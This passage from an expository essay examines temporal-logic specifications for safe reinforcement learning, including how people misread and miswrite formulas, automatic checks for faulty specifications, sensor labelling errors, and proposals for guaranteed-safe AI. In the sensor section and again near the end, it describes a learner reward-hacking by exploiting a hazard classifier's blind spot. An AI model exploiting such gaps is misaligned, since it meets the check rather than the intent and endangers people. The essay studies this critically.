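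The meaning of the formulas changes considerably. The table gives the value of G_λ ¬h for a robot that enters the hazard zone.

| First hazard at step | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | almost 1 | 0.63 |

With λ = 0.99, a hazard at step 1,000 barely lowers a trace's value. Discounting changes persistence even more. The discounted version of FG p scores a trace by its best single stretch of p, even if p fails afterwards, and earlier and longer stretches score higher. Discounting can also give a contradiction a positive value. No trace satisfies G p ∧ F¬p, but with λ = 0.99 for both operators, its discounted version has a value of about 1/2 on a trace where p holds for 69 steps and then fails.

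If all operators in a discounted LTL formula share one discount factor, a reward machine with ordinary discounted rewards expresses the formula exactly. With different factors, the best policy may need infinite memory, and Alur and colleagues leave open how to compute an optimal policy even when the MDP is known. Discounted LTL suits requirements for prompt responses, where earlier is better, but it is a poor replacement for a prohibition that should stay equally strict over time.

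### Guarantees in the limit

A designer who wants to keep the original formula and knows nothing about the probabilities can ask for convergence in the limit. The learner then produces an infinite sequence of policies whose satisfaction probabilities approach the best possible value, with no guarantee of when they will get close to it. The limit-average method of *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* was the first to achieve this for all omega-regular specifications.

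Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, take a more direct route for the requirement to reach a target, without translating it into rewards. Their algorithm guesses the missing information and keeps revising the guess. In stage k it assumes that p_min is 1/2ᵏ and aims for a tolerance and a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ as well. It samples the environment, builds a model and computes upper and lower bounds on the best chance of success from each state. The proof has three steps:

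1. At some stage the guess falls below the true p_min, and the PAC guarantee holds from then on.
2. There are finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between the best and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy must be optimal.
3. As in the limit-average method, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

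From some stage on, every policy is therefore exactly optimal. For the inspection robot, this is guaranteed for all but finitely many stages after stage 7, because its smallest probability is 1% and its second-best choice at the dock succeeds with probability 0.99. But the operator would need to know those numbers to work out the stage. The paper's worst-case bound on the gap is little help, because for an MDP with seven states, two actions and probabilities in whole percentages, it gives stage 229, which would require an impossible number of samples.

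In tests on nine standard benchmarks, policy quality stopped changing at stage 2 in the median case. On one benchmark, a model of processes competing for shared resources, the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16. The algorithm thus had an optimal policy long before its bounds could confirm that it was optimal, and in a safety case this confirmation matters as much as the policy.

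Palasamudram and colleagues argue that a learner for reachability can be turned into a learner for every omega-regular specification, since the problem reduces, as in probabilistic model checking, to reaching a winning part of the product of the system and the specification's automaton. Which parts are winning depends only on which transitions are possible. The learner must also discover these transitions, so the extension seems plausible but does not follow from the theorem about a known target alone.

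Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, achieve convergence in the limit without building a model. Their algorithm is undiscounted Q-learning with values fixed at 1 for target states and 0 for the other states where a run can end. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the discount to shrink errors at each update. Their proof instead uses the expected time until the run ends, which the learner doesn't need to know. On the same family of benchmarks, the better of their two versions needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the model-based method.

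The proof assumes that the agent can't stay forever among states where the run hasn't ended. A robot that may wait at its dock indefinitely violates this assumption. Chang and Bansal note that one can first merge each set of states where the agent can stay forever into a single state. In an unknown plant, however, the learner would have to find those sets from samples, and a rare exit from one of them is as easy to miss as a rare hazard.

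## Whether the specification says what its authors meant

A model checker's proof and a learner's guarantee both concern the formula as written. If G¬h ∧ G(a → F s) isn't what the plant's managers want, proving it doesn't help them. People make many mistakes when they read and write temporal logic. Hand-designed rewards also go wrong often, but there is little evidence that people do better with temporal logic. Supporters of formal specifications often argue that they do, because people can read a formula and see what it allows.

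### Reading a specification

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. None of the papers had tested whether anyone other than its own authors could interpret the specifications.

They then ran their own test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case gave a starting position and a list of constraints in signal temporal logic, and participants had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win. They could answer yes, no because some permitted plan loses, or no because no plan can meet the constraints.

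The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50%. Most errors were also of the more dangerous kind, because people were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

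Participants preferred an English version of the constraints to the raw formulas, but they did not score significantly better with it. People who knew formal methods did slightly better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. They recruited 55 people for a similar game with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Before answering, two groups drew permitted routes, either three that won or one that lost, and one of these groups also learned whether each route met the specification. After the researchers excluded eight people who had given up, the two groups scored 66% without feedback and 67% with it. A control group that drew nothing scored 62% in about half the time, and the difference in scores was not significant. Of the routes drawn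 without feedback, 34% broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

These experiments are limited because they used signal temporal logic rather than LTL, an artificial game and a single short session. Participants also had to consider every permitted plan, which is harder than reading a formula, and a model checker should do it whenever the intended outcome is itself a formula. The researchers deliberately left the model checker out because winning the game represented intentions that are hard to formalise. Neither team tested reward functions, so the results don't show that those are easier to read. The results are still good evidence that an operator's approval of a formula is a poor guide to whether it is right.

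### Writing a specification

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying misunderstandings of LTL after a robotics talk in which the speaker explained the logic incorrectly and the audience didn't notice. They tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. The table shows how often their answers were wrong.

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
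|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and the most common writing mistake was leaving out an "always" (G). For example, if a robot must stay stopped for good once it detects a fault, the correct formula is G(fault → G stopped). Someone who assumes that the outer G already makes "stopped" permanent writes G(fault → stopped), which lets the robot drive off as soon as the fault signal clears.

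Another mistake concerns F ("eventually"). Suppose the robot must be at its charger at exactly one step. Students and formal-methods researchers both gave answers of the form F(c ∧ X G¬c) to an equivalent question about a red light. They seem to have read F as referring to the first step at which c holds. But F can refer to any step, so the trace {c} ∅ {c} ∅^ω satisfies the formula even though the robot is at its charger twice. A correct version is ¬c U (c ∧ X G¬c).

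Even specialists can get "until" wrong. Greenman and colleagues give G(red) U ¬red as an example of an unsatisfiable formula, but under the standard semantics, any trace on which the red light is off at step 0 satisfies it. ¬red already holds at that step, so G(red) never has to hold.

Some of these errors come from English rather than logic. *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (Gordon, 2025) relates them to pragmatics, the meaning words carry beyond what they state. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) notes that "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then switches off, while "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't suggest that the robot leaves at once. LTL's U never requires the first condition to end, so only the motor sentence needs an extra ¬on.

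The participants answered questions about abstract lights and locomotives without a solver, so engineers with proper tools may make fewer mistakes. But the formulas were short, and a 28% error rate among researchers on one-line requirements is a bad sign for specifications with dozens of them.

### Training, restricted English and examples

People may be able to learn to avoid these mistakes. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe a free online tutor in which each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception. When a learner picks a wrong answer, the tutor shows a trace on which that answer and the correct formula disagree, and later questions focus on the learner's weak points. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common error was again a missing "always".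 These figures confirm the list of misconceptions, but the paper does not measure whether users improve.

Another response is to write requirements in restricted English, a fixed set of sentence patterns that software translates into formulas. This prevents syntax errors and can save engineers from writing the nested untils that some simple requirements need. But readers may still misinterpret a sentence because, as Henkel, Hauff and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, they rely on their intuition about English while the computer applies the formal semantics. The English constraints in Siu and colleagues' experiment didn't help participants either.

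A more promising approach is to ask people about traces instead of formulas. In PICK, a method that Prasad and colleagues presented in 2026, a program takes several candidate formulas and finds traces that satisfy one candidate but not another. For the two charger formulas above, {c} ∅ {c} ∅^ω is such a trace. The user only has to decide whether each trace is acceptable, and the program discards candidates that are inconsistent with the answers. If no candidates remain, it reports a problem. In a study with people who knew essentially no LTL, the median number of traces to classify was between 8 and 13, for sets of three to nine candidates.

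PICK also lets people use language models without trusting them. A model can turn an English requirement into several formulas in seconds, but its fluent explanation is weak evidence that any of them is right. A trace is a concrete behaviour that a plant operator can judge. However, if every candidate formula makes the same mistake, no trace separates them on that point, and the user may never see the behaviour that would reveal it.

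### Faults that software can find

A program can also check a specification for several typical faults without knowing what its author meant.

| Fault | Example | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied vacuously | G(a → F s), in a model where a typing error keeps a false at every step | Replace F s by "false" and check the design again |
| Contradictory | G(a → X siren) from one department and G(a → X¬siren) from another | Search for a trace that satisfies both and contains an alarm |
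| Impossible to implement | G(siren ↔ X smoke): the siren is on exactly when there will be smoke at the next step | Test whether any controller can satisfy the formula |
| Missing an environment assumption | GF full: the battery is full infinitely often, although the power may fail for good | Run the same test and inspect how the environment wins |

A design satisfies a formula vacuously if part of the formula makes no difference to the result. With "false" in place of F s, the response formula becomes G(a → false), which means there is never an alarm. If the design still passes, it passed the original formula only because no alarm ever occurred, and a robot parked at its dock would pass too. Vacuity isn't always a fault, though. The rule "if the robot enters the hazard zone, it leaves again" should hold vacuously in a good design, because the robot should never enter the zone. An engineer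 therefore has to look at each vacuity warning.

The two siren requirements contradict each other only when an alarm occurs, so the engineer has to add F a to expose the conflict. In general, the engineer has to add, for every conditional requirement, a formula stating that its trigger eventually occurs.

The smoke formula is satisfiable but requires the controller to predict the future. Whatever the controller does with the siren, the environment can make the formula false one step later. The author probably meant G(smoke ↔ X siren), in which the siren follows the smoke by one step, but put the X in the wrong place.

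For the battery, the synthesis program can return the environment's winning strategy, which is to cut the power and never restore it. The engineer can see from this which assumption is missing. But an assumption can also be too strong. Assuming that no alarm ever sounds makes the requirement to answer alarms trivial to meet, so the engineer should repeat the vacuity check after adding an assumption.

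None of these checks can show whether a formula matches what was intended. FG¬h, which allows any finite number of visits to the hazard zone, is satisfiable and implementable, and a robot can satisfy it non-vacuously. Greenman and colleagues add that testing the formula against a design may not help, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. If an engineer wrongly believes that the robot may drive off when the fault signal clears, the design and the formula will both allow it, and the model checker will find no counterexample.

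### Learning and refining specifications automatically

Another option is to demonstrate the task and let software infer the specification. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn a finite automaton whose transitions carry probabilities that reflect the demonstrator's preferences. In one test, an underwater robot had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first, while avoiding coral. From 1,000 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered the automaton's structure exactly and its probabilities to within 0.02 of the true values. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers generated the demonstrations from the correct automaton.

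The results were less reliable with few examples. In a second task, a robot had to reach a charging station, but if it got wet it first had to dry itself on a carpet. From five demonstrations, the algorithm learned both rules but also inferred that the robot must go from the carpet to the charger in a single step. The robot happened to do this in every demonstration that included the carpet, and the algorithm can't distinguish such coincidences from intended rules.

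When the algorithm was set to favour smaller automata, the same five demonstrations produced a specification that required reaching the charger but not avoiding any of the dangers. Watanabe and colleagues solve this by having a person supply a safety formula, which the algorithm enforces throughout learning. In their trials, no specification learned this way violated the formula. This division of labour is sensible because demonstrations of good behaviour contain few examples of what to avoid, but it still depends on the person writing the safety formula correctly.

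Software can also revise a specification when training fails. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which changes both the formula and the labelling function. In one example, a robot had to pass through a target region that contained a trap it couldn't escape. AutoSpec shrank the region to the part that successful runs had reached, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. In tests with 100 randomly connected rooms, it raised the rate from about 20% to about 60%. It could not help with a learning algorithm that produced no successful runs on part of the task, because it needs such runs to revise the specification.

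AutoSpec handles only tasks that end, and it is mainly an aid to learning. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. This guarantee is useful if the original was right. If the original left out the hazard zone, a run through the zone doesn't count as a failure, so it doesn't prompt AutoSpec to add the missing rule.

### When a sensor decides what is true

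AutoSpec changes labels to make a task easier to learn, and the labelling function can also be wrong about the world. A proof of G¬h shows only that the label h is never true. If a sensor or classifier sets h, the proof holds even when the robot is standing in a gas cloud that the sensor or classifier failed to detect.

For example, suppose there is gas on the robot's route on one trip in 100, and the robot turns back whenever its sensor reports any. The sensor misses the gas on 2% of those trips. The robot satisfies G¬h with probability 1 according to its labels, but it actually drives into gas on one trip in 5,000. Over 10,000 trips, it has about an 86% chance of doing so at least once.

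Over an endless run, even a tiny rate of false reports can determine whether an omega-regular formula is true. Suppose the sensor reports gas where there is none, at random, once in a million steps on average. A false report then eventually occurs with probability 1, so G¬h has probability 0 under every policy. If the system instead has any fixed chance of recording a false inspection s at each step, every alarm is eventually followed by a recorded inspection, and a robot parked at its dock satisfies G(a → F s) with probability 1.

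A learner can make this worse, because a run through an undetected hazard counts as a success. If the quickest route crosses a hazard zone that the camera can't recognise in the dark, a learner that satisfies the formula first and saves time second will take that route. This is a form of reward hacking that exploits a classifier's mistake instead of a badly chosen reward value.

Engineers can reduce the risk by labelling doubtful cases as hazardous, although the robot will then refuse some safe trips. They can also install two independent sensors and have a monitor report any disagreement. For a finite mission, they can include the sensor's error rates in the model and calculate the probability of entering the real hazard. The guarantee then depends on how well they measured those rates, which may differ in a plant that is dustier or darker than the test site.

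### Requirements that compare several runs

Even with perfect labels, a property of single traces can't express everything an engineer may want. Wayne (2026) discusses this in *What TLA+ can and can't check* for TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic. Interest in the language had risen that September after the creator of the programming tool Claude Code mentioned that an AI model had used TLA+ to find race conditions, bugs that depend on the timing of parallel processes. Wayne, who teaches and promotes TLA+, welcomed the interest but rejected the idea that formal methods would solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all.

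Wayne's argument applies to LTL as well, since both judge one run at a time. It rules out three kinds of requirement:

- Possibility. "This game can be won" is a requirement of the same kind as the robot always being able to get back to its dock.
- Comparison. "Energy-saving mode never uses more energy than normal mode" concerns two runs with the same actions in different modes. Neither run is wrong by itself.
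- Statistics over many runs. "The 95th-percentile response time is 5 milliseconds" doesn't prohibit any particular slow response.

Requirements on a set of runs are called hyperproperties, and they include many security requirements. For instance, the plant's owner may want to prevent outsiders from working out which chemicals are in store by watching the robot move. Detecting a violation requires comparing two runs with different chemicals but otherwise identical conditions, and finding that the robot moves differently.

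There are partial solutions. An engineer can put two copies of the robot into one model, give both the same alarms, run one in each mode and require that the energy-saving copy has never used more energy than the other. The comparison is then an ordinary invariant of the combined system. For a percentile, a probabilistic model checker can compute the probability of a response within the deadline and compare it with 95%. The formula still describes a single run, and the percentage is not part of it. Both solutions take more modelling work, and an engineer has to recognise that a requirement needs one of them.

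### Whether "harm" can be a proposition

Wayne also points out that nobody can verify a property without first expressing it in logic. Without a formal definition of a bird, for example, nobody can prove that an app recognises birds. This matters for proposals to apply formal specifications to general AI systems, where the property of interest is usually that the system does no harm.

The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Engineers already verify wheel brakes this way, but an AI system and its surroundings are far less limited. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*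 (2024), doubts that the world model can be good enough and expects guarantees about the physical world to cover only rough approximations of it over short periods.

G¬harm is easy to write, but somebody has to supply the labelling function for harm. One approach is to list particular events, such as a reactor exceeding a certain temperature. Engineers can measure these events and outsiders can check the list, but a general system can cause harm in ways that nobody listed. Another approach is to train a classifier on human judgements. The proof then covers the classifier's output rather than harm itself, and a capable system may find cases the classifier gets wrong, as the robot did with the dark shortcut.

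A third approach is to define harm directly. On a common philosophical account, an action harms somebody if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose the robot orders an evacuation and a worker breaks an ankle on the stairs, but would have died by staying. This run violates a rule against injuries, but the evacuation order isn't harmful under the comparative definition. Applying that definition requires a world model to work out what would have happened otherwise, and a decision about what counts as worse off.

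Defenders can reply that a specification only has to exclude everything unacceptable, even if it also excludes some acceptable behaviour. The inspection robot gives up a shortcut that is safe 99% of the time, which is an acceptable loss for the plant. I don't expect the same approach to work for a general assistant.

 A rule strict enough to block every answer that might contribute to an injury would also block most medical advice and much of chemistry.

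The reply is much stronger for narrow systems. A machine that makes DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and a controller can keep a reactor below its temperature limit. In both cases the hazards are few and instruments can detect them. The harm from an assistant's answers comes mostly from what people later do with them, and no instrument measures that. The proposal's usefulness therefore depends on how much of the danger from general AI has to pass through a few places, such as DNA synthesis machines, where engineers can say exactly what must not happen.
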